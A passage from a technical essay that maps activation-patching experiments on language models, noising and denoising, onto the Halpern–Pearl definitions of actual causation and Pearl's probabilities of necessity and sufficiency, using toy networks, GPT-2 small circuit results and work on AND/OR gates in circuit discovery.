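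Under the modified definition, if A and M can only be 0 or 1, M = 1 is neither a cause nor part of one. Noising M alone leaves L at 1, whether or not we freeze A at its clean value. Noising both components breaks the behaviour, but so does noising A alone, so the minimality condition, AC3, excludes the pair.

The run with A at 0 and M at 1 occurs in both analyses, and its interpretation depends on which component is the candidate. Its L of 0.5 was a null result when A was the candidate and M was frozen, but it is the sufficiency check that M has to pass when M is the candidate and A is corrupted background.

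The original and updated definitions can also differ on corrupted backgrounds. We can turn Halpern's example of the loaded gun that nobody fires into a patching experiment by letting heads P, Q and R stand for loading the gun, firing it, and a different gunman's shot. The behaviour occurs if P and Q are both 1 or if R is 1. The clean run has P = 1, Q = 0 and R = 1, and the corrupted run reverses all three values.

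Noising all three heads breaks the behaviour φ. If we restore P and leave Q and R corrupted, P and Q are both 1 and φ returns, so the original definition counts P = 1 as a cause of φ in the clean run. This is hard to accept, because Q was 0 in that run and R alone produced the behaviour. AC2(b^u) also requires φ to hold when we noise only R, leaving P clean and letting Q recompute. Q then goes back to 0 and φ fails, so the updated definition rejects this witness. Because φ depends on P only when Q is 1 and R is 0, no other witness is available, and the updated definition does not count P = 1 as a cause.

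### What a null result leaves open

If φ still holds when we noise X, we have ruled out only one witness. Under the modified definition, X could still be a cause with a different set of components frozen at their clean values, as in the toy network where M compensates for A. The older definitions also allow components to be frozen at other values. All three definitions allow any alternative value of X in the causal model, but a single corrupted prompt supplies only one.

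The choice of alternative value can reverse a result even in the toy network. With M frozen at its clean value of 1, L is 2A + 0.5. Noising A to 0 leaves L positive, but any value of A at or below −0.25 would make φ fail. M is not a but-for cause if its only alternative value is 0, but it is one if −2/3 is also allowed.

Wang and colleagues found a real case of this in GPT-2 small, where some heads detect that a name has occurred before and pass on the position of its first occurrence. Patching these heads with values from sentences that altered this position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the later heads that use the signal. Patching them with values from sentences that repeated a different name at the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. An experimenter with only the second set of sentences might have dismissed the heads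 as irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend considering everything that can vary in a task and, if necessary, using several sets of corrupted prompts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list other sources for the replacement value: a different input drawn from the same data, an average over the data, or zero. Wang and colleagues avoided zero because it is arbitrary and later components may rely on an activation's usual average. Kramár and colleagues define noising with a reference prompt, which excludes averages and zeros, values the component may never produce on any input.

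Halpern's definitions do not specify which of these values to allow, because each variable's set of possible values is part of the causal model. If every vector of numbers counted as a possible value, almost every head would be a but-for cause, since an extreme enough activation in almost any head would probably change the output. Restricting the alternatives to values that the component produces on some relevant set of prompts avoids this, but a null result then holds only for that set.

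A null result from plain noising refutes the narrower claim that X having its clean value rather than its corrupted value caused φ. On the contrastive reading described by Halpern and Pearl, that claim is true only if φ fails under X ← X(k). Even if φ holds under that intervention, X = X(c) may still be a cause of φ.

### Noising several components at once

When Wang and colleagues reversed both signals in the four heads that influence the name mover heads' queries, the mean logit difference fell well below zero. So on at least some prompts, φ with τ = 0 must have held in the clean run and failed after the patch. On those prompts, the four heads together satisfy AC1 and AC2(a^m), with an empty frozen set. They are a cause under the modified definition only if they also satisfy AC3, meaning that no smaller subset of them satisfies AC1 and AC2(a^m).

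Successfully noising a group shows, without any further runs, that the group contains a cause under the modified definition, but not which heads belong to that cause. The group must have a part that passes while no smaller part of it does, and that part is the cause. It contains at least one head, since patching nothing leaves φ in place. By Theorem 2.3, every head in it is a cause under the original and updated definitions.

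To show that all four heads together form the cause, we would have to show that each of the 14 smaller groups of these heads fails the test, because a single pass disqualifies the full group. Each failure is a null result and, like any other, is inconclusive. A pair of heads that fails when everything is recomputed may pass if we freeze a later head at its clean value or use a different corrupted prompt.

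Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually do not claim to have found the smallest set of components responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues test their 26-head circuit for what they call minimality, but this differs from AC3. For each head v, they look for a set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v noticeably changes the logit difference once K is knocked out. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference. K is knocked out in both of the runs being compared, so the test resembles the older definitions' test of a single head against a non-actual background. A set can pass the minimality test and still contain a smaller set whose removal breaks the behaviour.

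## Denoising: clean values in a corrupted run

A denoising experiment succeeds if writing the clean value of a component X into the corrupted run restores the behaviour. If the clean run is the actual one, a success is hard to interpret, because AC2 concerns interventions in the clean context c, while the experiment takes place in the corrupted context k. But we can describe the same run as an intervention in c and then see which clause it tests.

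### The same run, described from the clean context

Let D be the set of components downstream of X, and let W be everything else except X. W contains the earlier layers, the other heads in X's own layer, and the input embeddings, which are the vectors the network looks up for the tokens before the first layer. Only the embeddings depend directly on the tokens, so fixing all of them stops the prompt from affecting the rest of the network.

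Denoising is the intervention X ← X(c) in context k. It gives every variable the same value as the intervention X ← X(c), W ← W(k) in context c. This follows from the definitions and the order of a forward pass alone.

1. X has its clean value in both runs, because we write it in.
2. Every variable in W has its corrupted value in both. In the first run nothing has disturbed it, since it is not downstream of X. In the second we set it.
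3. The components in D compute their values from X, from W and from one another. The earliest of them receives the same inputs in both runs and so takes the same value, then the next one does, and so on up to the logits.

The embeddings of the two milk prompts differ only at the eighth word. Overwriting that embedding in a clean run would give all the later variables in W their corrupted values without further patches, so we could have put only the embeddings in W. The patched run would be the same, but the earlier components would then belong to Z, and AC2(b) would require us to try restoring them as well.

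The background W(k) is not actual because the prompts differ, so at least one embedding has a value it did not have in the clean run. Only the original and updated definitions accept such a background, so under the modified definition we cannot tell from a successful denoising run alone whether the restored value is a cause. For example, in the earlier toy network where M copies A, denoising M restores φ, but M = 1 is not even part of a cause under the modified definition.

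### Which clause a success tests

The witness for a denoising experiment is (W, W(k), X(k)). AC2(a) requires φ to fail when X and W both have their corrupted values. By the argument above, that run is the unpatched corrupted run, and φ fails there because the experimenter chose the corrupted prompt and the threshold to make it fail. AC2(a) therefore holds before any patching, and it holds for every component in the network, including those that have no effect.

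All the evidence about X has to come from the sufficiency clause. With X and D as the set Z, AC2(b) requires

[X ← X(c), W ← W(k), Z′ ← Z′(c)]φ

for every set Z′ of downstream components. If Z′ is empty, this is the denoising run. A successful denoising run is thus the one case of AC2(b) in which we restore nothing besides X. Two groups of runs remain:

- **Original definition:** restore every non-empty set of downstream components to their clean values, with X clean and all of W corrupted.
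- **Updated definition:** repeat all of these runs, including the one with nothing else restored, with only part of W corrupted and the rest of W recomputing from the clean prompt.

If each head and each MLP in GPT-2 small is one variable, head 9.9, a name mover head, has 27 components downstream of it: the MLP in layer 9, and the 12 heads and one MLP in each of layers 10 and 11. These components have about 134 million subsets, and one denoising run covers one of them. The updated definition also ranges over subsets of the other 128 heads and MLPs, which brings the total number of choices above 10⁴⁶, not counting the embeddings.

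These runs all fall between the denoised run and the clean run, in which no part of W is corrupted. Since φ holds at both ends, the remaining checks test whether it can fail anywhere in between.

### When one success is enough

Suppose we can order the values of each component so that its clean value is at least as high as its corrupted value, and that raising any component never lowers another component or L. Then one successful denoising run settles both sufficiency clauses. We derive this below from the definitions, since it is not a result from the literature on patching.

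1. In the denoised run, no component is above its clean value. X is at its clean value, W is at its corrupted values, and the components in D compute from inputs that are no higher than their clean ones.
2. Restoring some downstream components can therefore only raise them or leave them where they are, and whatever follows them cannot fall. L stays at least as high as in the denoised run, where it exceeded τ, so AC2(b) holds.
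3. If we stop corrupting part of W, those components recompute from the clean prompt. None of their inputs is below its corrupted value, so none of them ends up below its own. Again L cannot fall, and AC2(b^u) holds.

AC1 holds because the clean run shows the behaviour, AC2(a) holds because the corrupted run does not, and AC3 holds because X is a single component. Under this condition, if denoising X succeeds, X = X(c) is a cause of φ by both the original and updated definitions.

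The closest published work is an engineering paper, *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026), which applies all three definitions to diagrams that trace a system's failure through AND and OR gates to failures of its parts. In one example, people watching an underwater camera can ring a doorbell for fish waiting to migrate through a canal lock in Utrecht. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to raise the alert. Such trees contain no negation, so a further failure can never repair the system, and the ordering condition holds automatically.

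Engineers call a set of basic failures a minimal cut set if it makes the system fail and no smaller part of it does. The lock's minimal cut sets are the electricity failure alone and the two alert failures together. Caltais and colleagues prove that if all the failures in a minimal cut set have happened, each of them is a cause under the original and updated definitions. A basic failure that is enough by itself is a minimal cut set of one, and in that case their theorem agrees with the derivation above.

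The condition holds at best approximately in a language model. Unlike an event in a fault tree, an activation is a long list of numbers with no natural order from low to high. A head that attends more to one word must also attend less to others, because its attention weights add up to one. Nobody can verify the condition by testing one component at a time.

### Suppressing components

The condition fails if some component works against the behaviour, because restoring that component's clean value lowers L. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small are examples, since noising them raises L. Both are downstream of the name mover heads in layer 9. If denoising head 9.9 restored φ on some prompt, denoising head 10.7 as well might make φ fail again.

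In a toy version, A and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. N is 1 only if A and B are both 1, and it suppresses the behaviour. The logit difference is L = 2A + 2B − 1.5N − 1, and φ is the event L > 0.

| Run | A | B | N | L | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | holds |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | fails |
| A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | holds |
| A denoised, N restored to its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | fails |

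Denoising A succeeds, but the last run violates AC2(b), so this witness fails. Another witness satisfies AC2(a^m). If we noise A in the clean run and freeze N at its clean value of 1, L is again −0.5. All three definitions therefore count A = 1 as a cause.

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) explains why AC2(b) rules out Billy's throw as a cause of the bottle shattering. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock shatters the bottle, but not if we also restore the fact that his rock did not hit. No other witness makes his throw a cause. Denoising a backup component can similarly make it look like a cause when it isn't one.

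One more run can replace all the remaining checks if the experimenter knows which components suppress the behaviour, these suppressors act only on the logits, and everything else satisfies the ordering condition. In this run, the experimenter denoises X and sets every suppressor to its clean value. No check can give a lower L, because in every check the suppressors are at or below their clean values and the other components are at or above their values in the denoised run. If φ still holds, both sufficiency clauses hold. In GPT-2 small this would be only a rough guide, since head 10.7 can also influence the heads in layer 11.

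Suppressors also complicate experiments that denoise many components together. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that someone who finds half of the helpful components and leaves out all the harmful ones may seem to have recovered the whole behaviour, and they consider this problem unsolved. The harmful components stay at their corrupted values throughout such an experiment, which includes no runs that restore them.

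### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between the two directions with a circuit of three components inside a larger network. A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. In one version of the circuit, C is active when both A and B are, and in the other, when at least one of them is. The table also shows whether each definition counts A = 1 as a cause in the clean run, where all three components are active. B behaves the same way as A.

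| Circuit | Noising A | Denoising A | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | φ fails | φ still fails | cause | cause | cause |
| C = A OR B | φ still holds | φ returns | cause | cause | part of a cause, with B |

The verdicts are those of the forest fire. Patching C succeeds in both directions, so noising finds all three components of the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse. (The paper's paragraph on noising the OR circuit prints "denoising" twice where it means "noising".)

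In the OR circuit, denoising A succeeds and the gate satisfies the ordering condition, so A is a cause under the original and updated definitions. For the modified definition, we also need to noise A and B together in the clean run. More generally, suppose the ordering condition holds, denoising a head restores φ, and noising some group of heads in the same layer breaks φ. As long as this head stays clean, φ holds whatever happens to the rest of the layer, so any set of heads in that layer that breaks φ must include this head. A smallest such set is a cause under the modified definition, and the head is part of it. This argument also follows from the definitions, and it assumes that the alternative values lie between the corrupted and clean ones.

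In the AND circuit, denoising A fails even though A is a cause under all three definitions. With B corrupted, C stays inactive whatever A does, so the run cannot show that the output depends on A. In the clean run B is active, so noising A alone deactivates C. Under the modified definition, the failed denoising run rules out no witness. Under the other two, it rules out the witness with a fully corrupted background, but not the empty witness of the but-for test or a witness that corrupts only some of the background.

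A second example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how ordinary this situation could be. In an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron reads both words there and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising the head alone does not restore the prediction, because the neuron still receives a corrupted second word. Denoising the neuron does restore it, because the patched value comes from a run in which the neuron received both words. An experimenter who relied on denoising would therefore find the neuron but miss the head and the embeddings that feed it.

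Denoising components in groups finds some causes that single patches miss. Restoring A and B together restores the AND circuit's output, but restoring either one alone does not. In general, if two components in the same layer restore φ together and neither does so alone, each is a cause under the original definition, provided the ordering condition holds. The witness for A holds B at its clean value and the rest of W at its corrupted values. φ holds with A clean and fails with A corrupted, because the run with A corrupted is at best the one in which we denoise only B. The updated definition may reject this witness, because it also requires φ to hold when B is recomputed from corrupted inputs, and B may then return to its corrupted value. Fault trees avoid this problem because their basic events do not depend on one another.

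### Recovering gates by patching in both directions

If noising finds the inputs to AND gates and denoising finds the inputs to OR gates, an obvious remedy is to use both. Mueller recommends this, keeping a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or if injecting it produces the behaviour. Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, a component that breaks φ under noising is certainly a cause, but one that restores φ under denoising still has to pass the remaining sufficiency checks.

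OR gates had already caused problems for automated circuit discovery, the search for a small subnetwork that performs a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, x and y, whose MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is 1 if either head outputs 1. None of the three search methods it tested identified both inputs. One of them, ACDC, goes through a network's connections (edges) and permanently removes any whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount.

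Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the contrast between noising and denoising to classify edges. They add a third kind of gate to AND and OR, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute independently to a sum. Noising should find every input to an AND or ADDER gate, and denoising should find every input to an OR or ADDER gate. They therefore run a search in each direction and classify an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

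They first tested these expectations on a toy transformer like the earlier one, using three methods: ACDC, EAP (which estimates every edge's effect from gradients), and EdgePruning (which learns which edges to keep). With noising, all three found both inputs to the AND and ADDER gates. For the OR gate, ACDC and EdgePruning found one input, and EAP found neither. With denoising, the results for AND and OR swapped.

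ACDC finds only one input because it tests them in sequence. It noises A first and leaves it corrupted because the output doesn't change. It then noises B, and the output changes. This second step tests B against a non-actual background, as AC2(a) allows. The run just before it, with A corrupted and B clean, provides the first check of AC2(b). The search has found a valid witness for B under the original and updated definitions, but has discarded A, which has an equally good one. If ACDC had started with B, it would have found A and discarded B.

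The main experiments tested GPT-2 small on three tasks, which were the two-names task, choosing a later year, and grammatical agreement. The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges. To test the labels on the names task, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component, 30 times for each component, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. Removing two AND edges changed the predictions about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR edge changed them little, and removing two ADDER edges changed them much more than removing one. This test is better evidence for the labels than the sorting itself, because single patches cannot show how two edges combine.

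They also checked how much the discovered circuits depend on chance. For each method, they extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For the names task, the table shows how many more disagreements there were with noising alone than with both directions combined.

| Edges in circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
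| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Combining the two directions made the circuits more stable in every case. The gain was smallest for EAP, which finds no OR edges by noising and so never has to choose arbitrarily between them. Removing a combined circuit from the network also damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuit contained more of the relevant parts. However, the combined circuits run on their own reproduced the network's output about as well as those from noising alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves their contribution largely theoretical.

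On the names task, AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions. For example, heads that find an earlier occurrence of a word received edges both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that attend to the previous word. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected if these heads can substitute for one another. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. These OR edges are good candidates for it in a small language model.

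These labels do not yet establish actual causation, though. The searches average over many prompts, and in the denoising direction they measure any departure from the corrupted output, whether or not it restores the clean answer. An edge could therefore be labeled OR even if patching it only disrupts the corrupted answer.

The labels also depend on cut-offs. Chen and colleagues kept the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. When the denoising circuit was too small, the sorting mislabelled many ADDER edges as AND, and when it was too large, it mislabelled many as OR. They settled on circuits of equal size. But if two circuits have the same number of edges, each must have as many edges missing from the other, so the sorting yields equal numbers of AND and OR edges whatever the network. The nearly equal numbers they report for ACDC are therefore weak evidence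 about the balance of AND and OR edges in GPT-2 small.

An ADDER gate is also no longer a separate type of gate once we define φ by a threshold. In the toy ADDER of Chen and colleagues, the first head contributes 1 and the second 1.5, and corruption sets a head's contribution to zero. We define φ as the event that the sum of the two contributions exceeds a threshold τ.

| τ | Noising breaks φ for | Denoising restores φ for | Pattern |
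|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | neither head | each head | OR |
| 1.2 | the second head | the second head | one decisive head |
| 2 | each head | neither head | AND |

The same two heads can thus be overdetermining causes, joint but-for causes, or one cause and one non-cause. In the middle row, the first head fails both tests, but under the older definitions it could still be a cause if we may hold the second head at an intermediate value such as 0.7.

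*CLUE* (2025) uses the same sorting of edges to decide which parts of a model to change to make it unlearn something. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to track how circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B change during fine-tuning.

Patching single components in both directions can still miss causes. Chen and colleagues assume that each gate connects directly to the output, and they note that further gates in between make the effects hard to isolate. Suppose four heads produce the behaviour if A and B are both active or if C and D are. All four are active in the clean run and inactive in the corrupted one. Noising A leaves C and D to produce the behaviour, and denoising A does not restore it because B is still corrupted. By symmetry, all four heads fail both tests.

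Yet noising A and C together breaks the behaviour, while noising either alone does not, whatever else we freeze at its clean value. A is therefore part of a cause under the modified definition and, by Theorem 2.3, a cause under the original and updated definitions. The theorem of Caltais and colleagues gives the same result for those two definitions, since A and B form a minimal cut set. A's contribution shows only when B is clean and C or D is corrupted, and patching A alone in either run never produces that combination.

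## Which direction tests necessity and which tests sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda give the usual answer, which is that noising finds the activations necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising finds those sufficient to restore it. They add that the two directions are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other.

This answer agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definitions if the clean run is the actual one and the clean behaviour φ is the outcome. According to Beckers, Halpern calls AC2(a) a necessity condition and AC2(b) a sufficiency condition. The patching direction that tests necessity therefore corresponds to AC2(a), and the direction that tests sufficiency corresponds to AC2(b).

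### Patched runs and clauses

The table lists what the definitions imply about each kind of run when the clean run is the actual one. X is a single component and W is a set of background components. Any component the table does not mention is recomputed. "Witness fails" means the run rules out one witness and leaves all others open.

| Patched run | Clause tested | If φ fails | If φ holds |
|---|---|---|---|
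| X corrupted in the clean run (noising) | AC2(a) and AC2(a^m), nothing frozen | X is a cause under all three definitions | witness fails |
| X corrupted in the clean run, W frozen at clean values | AC2(a) and AC2(a^m) | X is a cause under all three definitions | witness fails |
| X corrupted in the clean run, W held at corrupted values | AC2(a) only | no verdict until the sufficiency checks | witness fails |
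| Several components corrupted together in the clean run | AC2(a) and AC2(a^m) for the group | the group contains a cause under the modified definition | witness fails |
| Corrupted run without patches | AC2(a) for the witness that denoising uses | always the case, by choice of prompt | not a usable prompt pair |
| X clean in the corrupted run (denoising) | first check of AC2(b) and AC2(b^u) | witness fails | the other checks remain |
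| The same, with downstream components restored to clean values | remaining checks of AC2(b), also part of AC2(b^u) | witness fails | X is a cause under the original definition once all these checks pass |
| The last two runs, with only part of the background corrupted | remaining checks of AC2(b^u) | witness fails under the updated definition | X is a cause under the updated definition once all checks pass |

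A component that passes the noising test is necessary only given the rest of the clean run, including any backups that respond to the patch. Passing the denoising test shows that a component is sufficient only given everything the two prompts share. For example, both milk prompts open with "John and Mary went to the store", so a head that restores "Mary" can depend on other heads for the information that a name comes next.

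### Taking the corrupted run as the actual one

Suppose the network received the corrupted prompt, and we want to know why it did not show the behaviour. The actual context is now k, the outcome is ¬φ, and the actual value of X is X(k), with X(c) as an alternative. The patched runs therefore have new roles in the definitions.

1. Denoising X changes X from its actual value and lets everything else respond. If φ returns, the failure has gone away, so X = X(k) is a but-for cause of the failure. By Proposition 2.2, it is a cause of the failure under all three definitions.
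2. Denoising X while freezing other components at their corrupted values keeps those components at their actual values. This is what AC2(a^m) requires.
3. Noising X gives X its actual value against a clean background, which is now the non-actual one. If φ breaks, the failure has occurred in that background, and the run has passed the first check of AC2(b).

So noising and denoising swap labels when we explain the corrupted run's failure instead of the clean run's behaviour. A successful denoising run shows that the component's corrupted value caused the failure, but we need further checks to establish what caused the clean behaviour. For example, in the toy network where M copies A, denoising M restores φ, so M = 0 caused the failure in the corrupted run under every definition. But under the modified definition, M = 1 is not even part of a cause of φ in the clean run.

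The exchange also explains why each direction has trouble with one kind of gate. If C = A AND B, the behaviour requires both components, so corrupting either one is enough to cause the failure. Both are corrupted in the corrupted run, so the failure is overdetermined, and denoising, which is a but-for test of the failure, misses both. If C = A OR B, the failure requires both components to be corrupted, so denoising finds both. The AND and OR results are therefore the same result about but-for tests, applied once to the behaviour and once to its absence.

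Chen and colleagues derive two more results with the same symmetry between AND and OR gates. The smallest circuit that best preserves the network's output contains every edge into the AND and ADDER gates and one edge into each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal most damages the output contains every edge into the OR and ADDER gates and one edge into each AND gate.

Heimersheim and Nanda are right that the two patching directions differ when the experimenter's question is fixed. But if we reverse the direction and also treat the other run as the actual one and its outcome as the one to explain, every row of the table still holds with "clean" and "corrupted" swapped.

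For some datasets, the two directions give the same success rates even with the fixed question. Let p be the milk prompt that should end in "Mary" and q the one that should end in "John". Copying X from q into p is noising if we call p the clean prompt and denoising if we call q the clean prompt. Suppose a dataset contains every such pair in both orders, and φ always means that the model prefers the clean prompt's correct name to the other one. The noising runs and the denoising runs are then the same set of runs. Apart from exact ties, a patch breaks the preference for "Mary" exactly when it restores the preference for "John". Patching any given component must therefore succeed equally often in both directions.

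*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses sentence pairs that could be treated this way. Each sentence has its own correct continuation, and the model has to prefer the right one in both.

When the corrupted prompt is made of random words, it removes all of the many things the network needs to produce "Prize" after "Nobel Peace". Noising can stop the behaviour by breaking any one of them, but denoising rarely brings it back by restoring just one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as typically high in sensitivity and denoising as typically low, and they recommend narrow prompt changes to moderate both. Such changes leave more of what the behaviour needs in place in the corrupted run.

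### When every component is pinned

In any patched run, each component is fixed at its clean value, fixed at its corrupted value, or recomputed from its inputs. If we fix every component, including the embeddings, nothing is recomputed and the base prompt no longer matters. Denoising X with the rest frozen at corrupted values then puts the network in the same state as noising the rest with X frozen at its clean value, so the logits are the same.

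The toy network where M copies A and L = 2A + 1.5M − 1 has four such states, and each can be described in either patching direction.

| A | M | L | Described as noising | Described as denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | nothing noised | A denoised, M recomputed |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | M noised | A denoised, M frozen at its corrupted value |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | A noised, M frozen at its clean value | M denoised |
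| 0 | 0 | −1 | A noised, M recomputed | nothing denoised |

The two directions differ only because M is recomputed after A is patched. Denoising A changes M to 1, and noising A changes it to 0. If we freeze M at 0, denoising A is the same experiment as noising M.

In the AND and OR circuits, A and B do not affect each other, so noising A and denoising B produce the same run, with A corrupted and B clean. In the AND circuit, C is inactive in this run, which one experimenter could report as showing that A is necessary and another as showing that B is not sufficient. In the OR circuit, C is active, so A is not necessary and B is sufficient. By symmetry, the four single-component experiments on A and B involve only two different patched runs.

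Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" circuit, in which a head feeds a neuron, is only an apparent counterexample, because the same three paths carry clean values in both experiments. Denoising two of them, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore "Prize", because the head recomputes and sends its clean output to the neuron along the third. In the noising direction, the experimenter has to leave all three paths clean.

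### Four scores for a circuit

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both directions of patching to a whole circuit and to everything outside it, which the post calls the environment. This gives four scores.

| Score | Patch | The circuit does well if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | clean circuit into the corrupted run | the behaviour returns |
| Necessity | corrupted circuit into the clean run | the behaviour disappears |
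| Completeness | clean environment into the corrupted run | the behaviour stays absent |
| Independence | corrupted environment into the clean run | the behaviour remains |

If the patches fixed the value of every component, necessity would be the same score as completeness, since both would test a corrupted circuit in a clean environment, and sufficiency would be the same as independence, since both would test a clean circuit in a corrupted environment. In the post's toy experiment, however, several circuits had perfect sufficiency and necessity, while only one scored highest on completeness and independence. Assuming that all four scores measure the output in the same way, the values of some components must have changed in response to the patches.

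In standard patching, when we patch either the circuit or the environment, the parts of the other that are downstream of the patch recompute.

The "Nobel Peace" example shows how the scores can then differ. Suppose the proposed circuit is the neuron alone. The neuron succeeds under both denoising and noising, so the proposal passes the sufficiency and necessity tests. To test completeness, we copy the clean embeddings and the clean head into the corrupted run. The neuron recomputes from clean inputs and "Prize" returns, so the proposal fails. To test independence, we corrupt the embeddings and the head in the clean run. The neuron's activation changes with them and "Prize" disappears, so the proposal fails again. The full circuit, with both embeddings, the head and the neuron, passes all four tests. If we had frozen the neuron whenever we patched the environment, the neuron alone would also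 have passed all four.

These two extra scores also test conditions in the Halpern–Pearl definitions. Let S₀ be the parts of the circuit that are not downstream of anything in the environment, and assume every embedding belongs to either the circuit or the environment. Relative to the clean context, the completeness run corrupts S₀, freezes the environment at its clean values and lets the rest of the circuit recompute. If φ fails, S₀ satisfies AC2(a^m), so it contains a cause of φ under the modified definition. The independence run is the first check of AC2(b) for S₀, with the environment as W, set to its corrupted values. When the circuit is the neuron alone, S₀ is empty and cannot pass either test.

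The post also finds that circuits with the same nodes but different edges all get the same scores. This is expected when patches overwrite nodes. To test the edges, an experimenter would have to give each path its own variable, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do.

### Pearl's probabilities

Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), gives "necessary" and "sufficient" definitions that fit the two patching directions more directly than AC2 does. They apply to a yes-or-no cause and a yes-or-no outcome. For patching, we can let the cause be present when X has the value from the clean prompt of a pair and absent when it has the value from the corrupted prompt. The probability of necessity, PN, and the probability of sufficiency, PS, are then

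PN = P([X ← X(k)]¬φ | X is clean and φ holds),

PS = P([X ← X(c)]φ | X is corrupted and φ fails).

PN is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. PS is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that both were absent. Over a set of prompt pairs, PN is the share of clean runs in which noising X breaks φ, and PS is the share of corrupted runs in which denoising X restores φ.

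PN and PS take different runs as the actual one. Swapping presence and absence in the definition of PN gives PS, which is the same swap of actual runs described above. The probability that X's clean value is sufficient for the behaviour therefore equals the probability that its corrupted value is necessary for the failure. A successful denoising run is evidence of sufficiency in Pearl's sense without further checks. AC2(b) requires further checks because it keeps the clean run as the actual one.

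Pearl also defines PNS, the probability that the outcome would respond to the cause both ways, occurring with it and not without it. His first lemma relates the three quantities:

PNS = P(cause and outcome both present) · PN + P(both absent) · PS.

Suppose that noising a head breaks φ in 30 of 100 pairs and denoising it restores φ in 80. Half of the 200 unpatched runs are clean and half are corrupted, so PNS = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. This means that patching the head changes whether φ holds in 110 of the 200 runs.

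*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024), which applies these probabilities to reasoning in language models, describes PNS as the probability that the cause is the only way of obtaining the outcome. That description is too strong. In the corrupted run of an OR circuit, A and B are both off. The outcome occurs if A is turned on and does not if A stays off, and the same is true of B, so neither is the only way to obtain it.

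Another of Pearl's results shows why noising and denoising usually give different numbers. He calls a cause exogenous if the way the outcome would respond to its presence or absence is independent of whether the cause is actually present. For an exogenous cause,

PN = PNS / P(outcome | cause present),

PS = PNS / (1 − P(outcome | cause absent)).

If φ holds in every clean run and in no corrupted run, both denominators equal 1, so PN and PS would have to be equal. Pearl's bounds on PNS would force both to be 1, so every patch would succeed in both directions. This fails for most components because they are not exogenous. The prompt determines both X and the background, so whenever X is clean, the rest of the network is clean too. In a medical study, this would be confounding. The exception is a component that carries the whole difference between the prompts, such as the embedding of the eighth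 word in the milk prompts, because patching it turns either run into the other.

Pearl says that PS concerns an active process capable of producing the effect, while PN concerns the absence of alternative processes that could sustain it. Two of his lemmas make this precise. Adding an independent condition that could block the outcome leaves PN unchanged, because PN is conditional on the outcome having occurred, which means nothing blocked it. Adding an independent alternative cause leaves PS unchanged, because PS is conditional on the outcome not having occurred, which means the alternative was inactive. Denoising can therefore find a head that has a redundant partner, while noising can find a head whose contribution depends on a second condition.

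A necessary cause can be a poor explanation. In Pearl's example, a fire in a room would not have started without oxygen, yet nobody would cite the oxygen as the explanation. Noising with a matched prompt avoids identifying most such background conditions as causes, but replacing a component's output with an average or zero does not.

*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) encountered this problem in a model that makes decisions while reading patient notes. It measured the importance of each of 1,600 attention heads by replacing the head's output with its average over the note. At points in the notes where the model had nothing to decide, 309 heads still showed a significant positive effect and 282 a significant negative one. The paper therefore discounts heads that matter everywhere. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) similarly keeps a head only if removing it hurts the target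 task more than it hurts three matched comparison tasks.

### Stronger kinds of sufficiency

In ordinary speech, calling something sufficient suggests that it would work in more than one situation. Beckers defines three grades of causal sufficiency, which translate to patching as follows.

- **Weak sufficiency:** φ holds on every prompt when we set X to its clean value and let everything else compute.
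- **Strong sufficiency:** on every prompt, the clean value of X fixes a whole set of variables that includes the outcome, whatever values the variables outside that set take.
- **Direct sufficiency:** φ holds on every prompt when X has its clean value, whatever values all the other components take.

Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency. Beckers also defines a version of each that considers only the actual context.

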